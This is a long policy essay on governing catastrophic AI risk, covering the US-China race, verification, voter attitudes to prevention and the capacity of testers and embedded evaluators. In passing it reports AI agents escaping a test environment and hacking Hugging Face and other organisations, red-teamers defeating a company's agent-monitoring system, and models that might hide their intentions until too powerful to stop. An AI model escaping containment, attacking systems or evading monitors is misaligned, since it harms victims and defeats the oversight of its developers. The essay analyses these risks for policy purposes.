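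If the controls work, they lengthen the American lead and leave more time for safety. But they also make an agreement harder to reach and give China a reason to make its own chips. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they try to make their own chips, but he thinks they are "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

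### How close is the race?

Some independent evidence supports Amodei's estimate that the American lead is six to 12 months at most. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months.

Estimates like these are rough. They rely mostly on models that outsiders can test, and a company may have a much better one that it hasn't released, as Anthropic did while it held back Mythos. A model may also look more capable than it is if its developer trained it to do well on popular tests or to imitate an American model's answers.

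A six-month lead would still leave room for some caution. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about a quarter of it, even if the delay slowed the company by the full six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimates that the longer waiting period Amodei wants in law would use up about two months, which would leave about four even if China didn't slow down. The slowdown that Lifland and his colleagues want would last many years, several times longer than the lead.

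A six-month American lead might also last more than six months during a pause, because Chinese developers learn from American models. If having fewer new models to imitate slowed them by half a month for each month of the pause, the lead would last 12 months. But a thief who copied an American model's weights could erase the lead overnight, so better security may provide more time for safety than rushing does.

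### What would inspectors have to check?

A slowdown of several years would need an agreement with China and a way to check that both sides comply. Inspectors would probably start with chips, because training a large model takes a huge number of specialised ones, while anyone can copy a model onto a hard drive. A developer would need about 32,000 H100 chips running at 40% of maximum speed to complete 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. With cooling, these would use roughly 45 megawatts, as much electricity as about 35,000 American homes. Satellite images and power records could help inspectors find a site of that size.

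Finding every chip is harder. Investigators recently found some of Nvidia's advanced B300 chips in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. Congress is considering a Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location. Three Republican committee chairmen asked in November for the act to be included in the annual defence bill, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*. Location checks would help inspectors count American chips, but inspectors could count Chinese chips only if China opened its factories to them.

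Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. From the outside, a data centre running an existing model for millions of people looks much like one training a new model. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory. The developer would keep records of the training run, and inspectors could repeat parts of it to check that the records matched the snapshots.

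To help check whether a rival is keeping to limits on AI, governments could already use satellites, visit declared sites, interview staff and protect whistleblowers. More detailed checks aren't ready. Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in a 2025 report that countries could eventually check large-scale AI development in six largely independent ways, including security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to chips and whistleblower programmes. But some of the technology didn't exist yet or hadn't been through demanding tests.

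Chatham House says China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. American companies would probably object too, since Anthropic redacted evidence from the published findings of evaluators it had invited. Baker and colleagues looked for methods that would protect such secrets, but each side would still have to trust that the other hadn't turned a monitoring device into a spying device.

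Better training methods would make all of this harder. If they halved the computing power needed each year, a run that takes 32,000 chips today would take 4,000 in three years and be much easier to hide. An agreement would have to lower its limits over time. It would also have to cover research into better methods, which doesn't need one enormous training run.

### How did rivals agree to give up missiles?

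Chatham House may be right about what China can accept today, but governments can change their positions, as the Soviet Union did on inspections. It had rejected inspections on its territory for decades because it saw them as spying. In 1987 it signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which it and the United States agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each country's inspectors visited the other's bases and kept a permanent watch outside one of its missile plants. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991.

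Several things made the agreement possible. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to reduce tension and military spending. Missiles are large enough for inspectors to count. A total ban is also easier to check than a limit, because finding a single missile proves a violation. Both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither would have been defenceless if the other had cheated.

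An AI agreement would have fewer of these advantages. Companies use the same chips for ordinary business and for building superintelligence, and a government might fear that one secret training run could decide the contest. A ban on training runs above a certain size would share the missile treaty's most useful feature, since any run that large would be a violation.

The United States began putting new missiles in Europe in 1983, which gave the Soviet Union a stronger reason to negotiate. This partly supports Buchanan's view that America should build a lead in AI and then use it to put safety first. But building more missiles doesn't make them harder to control, whereas building more powerful AI as a bargaining chip could cause the disaster that an agreement was supposed to prevent.

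### Can other countries bring the two sides together?

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from AI. At the next summit, in Seoul, the companies made their promises on safety frameworks. In Paris in 2025, the French hosts put more emphasis on investment and the public benefits of AI. China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit and focused on development and wider access to AI. Over this period, the summits moved away from catastrophic risks while AI became more capable.

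Chatham House thinks the rivalry has also discouraged other countries from setting strict rules. Many developing countries depend on the United States or China for AI and don't want to risk losing access. The European Union fears an American backlash and slower growth. The United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it, but the United States voted against appointing the panel's 40 members in February 2026. The UN generally can't overrule a powerful member, and because it seeks consensus, its agreements can be weakened to what the least willing country will accept.

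Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both rivals, to put catastrophic risks back on the agenda. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wanted a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out its four principles:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
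- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham was responding partly to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute also thought AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but was highly uncertain about this.

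The Manchester summit will take place on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. A third of Christiano's three years will have passed by then, and Burnham has admitted that the world can't wait that long. The G20 also can't enforce what its members agree, and Britain hasn't yet passed a law that requires frontier developers to do what Burnham is asking.

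The institute may be able to help sooner, because American and Chinese officials could both use a good test without signing an agreement. The institute plans to publish proposals for international standards before the Miami summit, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

### Is China an excuse?

Many safety measures would shorten the American lead only slightly or not at all. A company can keep training a model while an auditor examines its records. The table compares the delay from several measures with a six-month lead, cautiously assuming that China wouldn't slow down at all.

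| American measure | Likely cost to the lead |
|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports | Almost none |
| Independent audits during development | Little, unless they uncover a serious problem |
| A 30-day government review before release | Up to a month for the release, but training could continue |
| A 60-to-90-day wait before using a new model for capability research | About two months by the time AI research is fully automated, on the AI Futures Project's estimate |
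| A slowdown of several years | More than the whole lead |

The companies' promises support the objection. Those that signed the White House Accord have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Developers already let the government see new models up to 30 days early under a voluntary arrangement. If these steps don't make the United States lose the race to China now, it's hard to see why they would if Congress made them compulsory.

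The US government has also been willing to give up some of its lead for other reasons. When it restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, Scribner reports, Anthropic had to take both models offline, and Mythos returned only in a limited form after the company added safeguards. Selling H200 chips to China also helps American developers' main foreign rivals. Trump argues, reasonably, that China will otherwise make its own chips, but he is still willing to trade some of the lead for something he values, and he could do the same for safety.

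China's own rules weaken the argument that regulation would leave a country unable to compete in AI. Chinese companies must undergo security assessments, yet they remain within about a year of the leading American companies. These assessments mostly cover chatbots' output, though, so they don't show how much a long safety review would hold a company back.

Rivalry is a much better explanation for the lack of a long pause. If Christiano is right that no reliable fix for loss of control exists yet, auditors could warn people about a dangerous model but couldn't make it safe. Researchers might need years to find a fix, and the United States would give up its lead if it paused for that long and China didn't slow down too.

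## Do voters and officials act only after a disaster?

Perhaps voters and politicians don't pay to prevent a disaster until they have lived through one like it, which nobody can do with extinction. That could explain why Congress hasn't required AI companies to report incidents or hire independent auditors. Fear of China can't explain it, because neither step would reduce the United States' lead much.

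### How do people think about extinction?

People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can remember examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Someone who has just watched news of a plane crash may be nervous about flying, although flying is no more dangerous than before. The habit works fairly well for common dangers such as car accidents, but people have no examples of human extinction to remember. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites research suggesting that people neglect new kinds of risk and rare catastrophes for this reason.

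People also respond weakly to the number of lives at stake. In an experiment from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked different groups of Americans how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average offer was about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If people think about human deaths in the same way, a threat to eight billion people may not worry them much more than a threat to one city.

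Schubert and his colleagues used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to test whether people see extinction as uniquely bad. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who chooses the difference between the second and third thinks extinction is much worse than even an enormous catastrophe that humanity could recover from.

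The experiment had 1,251 participants in Britain and 855 in the United States, and different groups answered different versions of the question. The table shows how many chose the second difference.

| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
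| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but if humanity survives, the future will be wonderful | 77% | 67% |

Participants seem to have thought mainly about the victims. When the victims were zebras, or when people were made sterile instead of killed, more participants seem to have considered what would be lost if a species disappeared, though the American result for sterility could be due to chance. Oxford students gave similar answers, with 37% choosing the second difference in the basic version and 77% in the version with a wonderful future. Among people who already worked on existential risk or cared most about it, 86% chose the second difference without any prompting.

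The majority's answer is correct if only people alive today count. A catastrophe that killed 80% of them would kill about 6.4 billion, and killing the rest would add only 1.6 billion deaths. Even on this view, extinction would be the worst disaster in history, so the result does little to explain why governments don't try harder to prevent it. In another part of the research, 183 Americans rated how strongly they felt that humanity must prevent extinction, and the average was 6 out of 7.

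*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) offers a better explanation. When 251 Americans ranked eight issues, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. But its rank varied more between people than it would have if everyone had ranked the issues at random, so many people must have put it near the top and many others near the bottom.

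The median American in one sample put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. But the Americans said the chance would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction became society's highest priority, and the Chinese participants said 40%.

The researchers tried to change this with 1,000 other Americans, half of whom were asked to first consider a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This cut the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, which suggests that people hadn't fully taken in how many lives were at stake. But it made no clear difference to how they would divide resources between preventing extinction and everyday problems such as healthcare. Both groups already leaned slightly towards preventing extinction, even though it had come sixth in the ranking, so public opinion on the subject evidently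 depends a lot on how the question is asked.

The psychological account explains why extinction doesn't dominate politics, but it doesn't show that the public opposes prevention. The median American thought the world spent 2% of its income on reducing extinction risks and should spend 11%.

### Do voters reward prevention?

Politicians may still neglect prevention if it doesn't win votes. The best-known evidence comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009). The paper matched presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 US counties with federal spending on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and on preparedness, such as flood defences and plans for earthquakes.

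Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time and removed nationwide swings between elections, so a county's usual politics or a president's general popularity couldn't explain their results. They also controlled for the amount of damage and the previous vote.

When disaster relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the county's vote. On average, $27,000 of relief bought one extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, although it was a much better use of money. Each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage over the next four years and about $15 in the long run. An additional dollar might prevent less if governments had already paid for the most urgent projects. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on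 preparedness.

Relief won votes only when the money went straight to individuals. Voters didn't reward relief spent on something shared, such as clearing debris, just as they didn't reward prevention. So although this looks like strong evidence that voters care only about what happens after a disaster, they may care less about timing than about whether they receive money themselves. A safety law that prevents an AI catastrophe wouldn't give them a direct payment.

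Voters may not have known how much the government spent on prevention, so the study doesn't show that they dislike it. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, in which 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20% preferred relief. A smaller survey in 2023, after worries about Covid had faded, gave similar results.

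Participants also judged imaginary governors running for re-election. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and others had refused to. Spending more on prevention helped a governor about three times as much as spending more on relief. Gilens and colleagues also found 11 state referendums on disaster prevention that legislators had put on the ballot, and voters approved nine of them.

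People sometimes tell pollsters they support things they wouldn't vote for, and some of the referendums followed a disaster. The two studies are still consistent if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief. A politician who believes this has little reason to advertise prevention, so voters rarely get the chance to reward it.

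Gilens and colleagues found no sign that living through a disaster made people more supportive of prevention, which agrees with earlier research. Similarly, Healy and Malhotra found that the government gave more relief to counties that suffered more damage, but not significantly more money for preparedness.

Officials often say that governments need a disaster to make them act. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology in governments, international bodies, companies and charities. In late 2019, months before the Covid pandemic, a health adviser feared that the world would take pandemics seriously only after a bad one, just as the United States had rethought terrorism only after September 11. Another interviewee blamed a lack of time, and compared legislators to "single parents with three jobs".

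The researchers found their interviewees through contacts, so these views may not be typical. One interview also includes a counterexample, in which policy changed without a disaster. The interviewee had persuaded a senior congressional aide to take catastrophic risks more seriously, and together they changed a few words in a directive, which meant the government would spend a significant amount on ethics research.

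### What do disasters teach governments?

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that pushes a neglected problem onto the agenda. Geoffrey Hinton thinks AI has just had one. In a November 2026 interview with the Guardian, he compared that summer's attack on Hugging Face to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, according to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI*. He expects an AI "Chernobyl" by the end of 2027, such as a huge power cut or a week-long collapse of the financial system. He said the world would recover, but the disaster would bring world leaders other than Trump to their senses, according to 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót az AI alapjainak Nobel-díjas* (2026).

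In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of a reactor core melted. The accident released little radiation, and most studies have found no clear health effects, but it frightened the country. President Carter appointed a commission within two weeks, and it reported in October. Regulators then demanded better training, control rooms and emergency plans, and the industry began its own inspections.

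The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to safety changes in the American nuclear industry, which is roughly what people hope a small AI accident would do for AI. But it didn't prevent the far worse accident at Chernobyl seven years later. The Soviet Union had different reactors and a secretive government, and it didn't make the same changes. An AI accident in California might likewise teach Americans a lot without making a Chinese developer any more careful.

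Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a treaty requiring countries to warn one another about nuclear accidents. Chatham House also credits the disaster with new international safety norms, and the 2008 financial crisis with stricter rules for banks. But it warns that crises haven't reliably produced good rules.

Officials at the US Federal Emergency Management Agency told Healy and Malhotra that after a 1989 earthquake in California and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, critics had concentrated on the government's failure to help victims. This was one reason the agency came to focus more on relief than on preparedness.

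After September 11, the U.S. government focused on terrorism. Excluding grants to fire departments, spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. Both disasters got the government's attention, but after September 11 it prepared better for another attack while neglecting storms.

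### When have people acted before a disaster?

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Nobody had been hurt, but the scientists worried that an altered bacterium might spread disease. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the experiments with safeguards matched to the danger, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules based on these safeguards in 1976.

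The biologists had several advantages over people who want to slow AI down. The National Institutes of Health paid for much of the research and could stop funding a laboratory that broke the rules. Few companies stood to make money from the technology yet. Scientists also had safeguards that worked, so the pause lasted only months. AI companies, by contrast, get their money from investors and customers. If Christiano is right, no one yet has a reliable safeguard against loss of control.

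People can also act before a disaster, even when it costs a great deal, as they did with the year-2000 problem. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

The danger from the Y2K bug was easy to prove, because a programmer could set a computer's clock forward and watch the program fail. Everyone knew the deadline, and programmers knew how to fix the problem. A bank that did nothing stood to lose its records and customers, so it had reason to pay for repairs. With AI, experts disagree about whether and when a catastrophe will happen, and most of the harm would fall on people outside the company that caused it.

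Both cases also show why prevention can be thankless. The government relaxed its DNA rules as the early fears faded, and some people concluded that the year-2000 repairs had wasted money. They had some evidence, since countries that spent much less also had few problems. If AI never causes a catastrophe, people will have the same argument about whether the precautions worked or the danger was imaginary.

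### Did the summer of 2026 change anything?

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both companies disclosed further incidents in September.

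If politicians act only after something goes wrong, most of the year's political activity should have started after the attack. The table lists the main American steps in order.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Did it begin before the July attack? |
|---|---|---|
| March | The White House sends Congress a legislative framework | Yes |
| May | Trump and Xi agree to start talks on AI safety | Yes |
| June | The government suspends foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models | Yes |
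| 23 July | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act | Almost certainly |
| Late summer | Three senators negotiate a bill on catastrophic risks | Unclear |
| September | Sanders and Casar introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Unclear |
| 24 September | Trump and Xi agree to set up a channel for AI incidents | The talks did, but probably not the channel |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord | No sign of it |
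| November | House members form an AI safety caucus | No sign of it |
| 20 November | Trump says he and Xi will set up "joint guardrails" | No sign of it |

The two House bills were probably not written in response to the Hugging Face attack, although members introduced them a week after the company disclosed it. Lawmakers could hardly have written the FRONTIER Act, with its three tiers and system of licensed verifiers, in a week. Crowell & Moring even date that bill to June, although the official record says July. The AI Kill Switch Act excludes structured testing, which is how the attack began. A bill written in response to the attack would probably have covered such testing.

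American politicians, California and the European Union didn't need an accident to start working on AI, and the Californian and EU laws were already in force. The attack may still have sped up their work and won it support. Crowell & Moring expect the new Congress to focus on cybersecurity, especially given the recent breaches.

The incidents' effect on Trump is less clear. After the attack he still wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. By late November he worried that AI might be "too super", but by then he had also met Xi again and lost both chambers of Congress.

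By early December, Congress still hadn't passed a law on catastrophic risk from AI. Five months is a short time for Congress, and an election took up much of it, so this doesn't prove that the warning failed. If the incidents affect federal law, they will probably do so in 2027.

### What did voters want in November?

Public concern about AI also grew before any disaster. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. ChatGPT had become popular by then. In 2025 a Gallup survey found that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly.

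Neither poll is strong evidence of demand for preventing extinction. People might be concerned about AI because it could take their jobs, or support rules on "AI safety and data security" because they want companies to protect their medical records. In experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found that people worry more about immediate harms from AI than about existential ones.

The midterm elections on 3 November raised the same difficulty. Crowell & Moring reports that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Lau and colleagues cite a similar finding from NBC and write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy.

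But the poll asked about two issues at once. A voter who was angry about a noisy data centre or a higher electricity bill would give the same answer as one who feared an AI takeover, so the 56% figure doesn't show how many of these voters were thinking of superintelligence.

Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that the issue mattered a lot to them. A new data centre is easy to see, and the people who live near it bear much of the burden, so it has little in common with a remote risk to everyone on Earth.

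Some winning candidates did campaign on more extreme dangers. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in the same state, built his campaign on opposing local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. California elected Scott Wiener, who wrote several of the state's AI laws. Their victories show that a candidate can support strict limits on AI and still win. But all three are Democrats who ran in a very good year for their party, so they might have won whatever their positions on AI.

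### Could a small accident be enough?

Many people hope that an AI accident will be bad enough to frighten governments but not bad enough to do lasting damage. This has happened in other industries. Aviation became extremely safe partly because investigators studied each crash and regulators acted on what they learned.

People can also fail to recognise a warning. Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at a reactor in Ohio, and the operators made a similar mistake. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors wrote memos about the danger, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

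The Hugging Face attack is also open to different interpretations. Hinton sees it as a warning of something much worse. An optimist could argue that it shows companies can cope with their own mistakes, because it happened during a test, people discovered it within days, and OpenAI then paused some of its training.

Even politicians who take the attack seriously may fix only the part of the problem they have seen. Crowell & Moring describe two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. A third, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would lead to standards for using agents securely. The new House caucus plans to investigate after AI systems malfunction and advise Congress on how to respond. These ideas are sensible, and better security might well prevent a larger attack, but they would do little about a model that behaved well until it was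 too powerful to stop.

That kind of model might also give no warning. Even if small accidents were ten times as common as catastrophes and both happened at random, a catastrophe would come first about one time in 11. The odds could be worse for loss of control, because an AI system capable of taking over might also be able to hide its intentions until then. Hinton himself said in the interview that "if it takes over, you don't get a second chance." His hope of an AI Chernobyl depends on people being able to recover from the first big disaster.

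Governments can respond better to an accident if they decide in advance what they would do. Chatham House argues that the quality of rules made after a crisis depends heavily on the preparation before it. Congress now has several detailed bills that it could take up quickly if something worse happened in 2027. Lawmakers already know of some gaps in these bills, such as the AI Kill Switch Act's exception for testing, and could close them without waiting for another accident.

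## Can governments keep up with AI?

Some officials want to act before anything worse happens, but they may not be able to. To prevent an AI catastrophe, a government would have to pass rules before advances in AI made them outdated, employ people who understand the technology, and find out what companies are doing in private.

### How slow is the law?

Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei thinks that in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He worried that policymakers' first steps were at least a year behind.

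The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but couldn't enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. AI changed greatly in that time. METR measures AI progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. It put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about three and a half minutes. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that an early version of Mythos, tested in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours, more than 270 times as long. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, but even 8.5 hours would be more than 140 times GPT-4's result. These figures measure what AI can do, not how dangerous it is, but they show that the technology had changed substantially by the time the Commission could enforce its rules.

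The Indian Express' *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, a reprint of a New York Times article based on more than 20 interviews, reports that the EU AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe. It is therefore unclear whether the European Commission could punish anyone for an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

Legislators chose some of this delay by building in two years of grace periods after the Act came into force in August 2024. Without these, the process would have taken a little over three years.

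Governments can also move much faster when they want to. In June, American officials used existing export controls to restrict Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without waiting for Congress. In Congress, Trahan and Obernolte quickly drafted a bill on safety testing after Anthropic warned in April that Mythos was too dangerous for the public, but Trahan says few colleagues shared their urgency. Some wanted to put off such a technical subject until after the midterms, and others didn't want to restrain an industry that Trump wanted to keep free of rules.

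In September, Senator John Kennedy said that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the weeks after them too (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). The one exception he saw was his own bill, which would make companies keep a kill switch. He planned to put it to the Senate by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any senator can block by objecting.

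Amodei's essay also gives a reason for delay unrelated to slow institutions. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought nobody knew enough about the risks to write good rules, so it recommended disclosure laws first and stricter laws once the dangers were clearer. Amodei now thinks governments should regulate frontier models much as they regulate aircraft. A government that had followed Anthropic's earlier advice would have been late in the way he describes.

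Congress could write laws that work better when agencies are slow. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) suggests giving agencies firm deadlines, with default rules that take effect if an agency misses one, as Congress did for hazardous waste. Senator Mark Kelly's plan would give agencies six months to publish safeguards for each level of AI hazard. The choice of default matters a lot because it can reduce public protection when officials fall behind. Under a framework examined by the Institute for Security and Technology, for example, a developer could release its model if government testers missed their deadline.

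### Who tests the models?

Three public bodies do most of the technical work on frontier models in Britain, the United States and the European Union. The British figures below are from Mint's *AI oversight* and The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, and the American figures are from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

| Body | Money in 2026 | Staff | Can it give a company orders? |
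|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million ($88 million) | About 100 | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | $10 million, plus half of a two-year $10 million loan | Less than a third of the British number | No |
| AI safety unit in the EU's AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | About 40 | Yes, through the Commission |

Britain has the most expertise but no frontier AI law. The EU has a law, but the unit has only about 40 people, and the EU did not appoint the 60 scientists who advise on frontier models until June 2026. The United States has most of the leading companies, but its testers have little money and no legal power.

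The American centre has also struggled over the past year. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials have asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Some critics fear political interference, while others think being closer to Trump could bring the centre more money.

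All these budgets are far smaller than a frontier developer's. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That is about $33 million a day, a rate that would use up the American centre's regular annual budget in about seven hours and the British institute's in less than three days.

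Testing a model costs far less than building one, so a regulator doesn't need to spend nearly as much as Anthropic, and its budget is better compared with those of other regulators. Kornbluh notes that the US Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion a year overseeing drugs, 210 times what Congress gives the AI centre.

A government institute with a hundred capable staff can still find many weaknesses in AI models. The British institute told the Times that it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. One of its teams got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. According to Transformer, the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable all list weaknesses that the British institute found, but none from its American counterpart. The American staff may have found some and reported them privately.

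Governments struggle to hire such people because companies pay far more. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that he wanted experts to come to the centre for "tours of duty" (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). *The AI Adoption Gap*, an essay on the US government's own use of AI, lists other obstacles: complicated purchasing rules, outdated computer systems and staff who gain little by trying anything new. It warns that governments can't put this work off until a crisis, because new employees need vetting and agencies need time to learn to use new tools. If AI progress is speeding up, the gap between an agency's AI and the latest AI will grow each year even if the agency stays only one year behind.

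### What do companies know that regulators don't?

A developer knows what its unreleased models can do, how they behaved in training, what its tests found and which incidents it hasn't made public. Outsiders depend on the company for most of this information. Some laws now require companies to report serious incidents, but officials still can't see what a company leaves out of its report.

Companies don't know everything about their own systems either. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents. They found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result. A regulator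 who relied on a company's incident reports would therefore miss whatever the company's monitors had missed.

Outsiders can also find mistakes in a company's reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI systems that automate AI research, and judged that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the survey had too few participants and badly framed questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially at an earlier stage.

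AI companies have sometimes been quite open. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. But they took part voluntarily, so any of them could refuse next time.

### What would embedded evaluators change?

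An outside tester usually sees a model shortly before its release. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that an embedded evaluator could follow the model's development and ask staff why they made particular decisions. This access matters most for the risk of losing control of AI, since a model could do harm before its release or behave well only during tests.

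How much evaluators can learn depends on their contracts, which vary widely. The table draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
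| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run | A second assessment still awaits agreement on its scope |
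| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to real oversight. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

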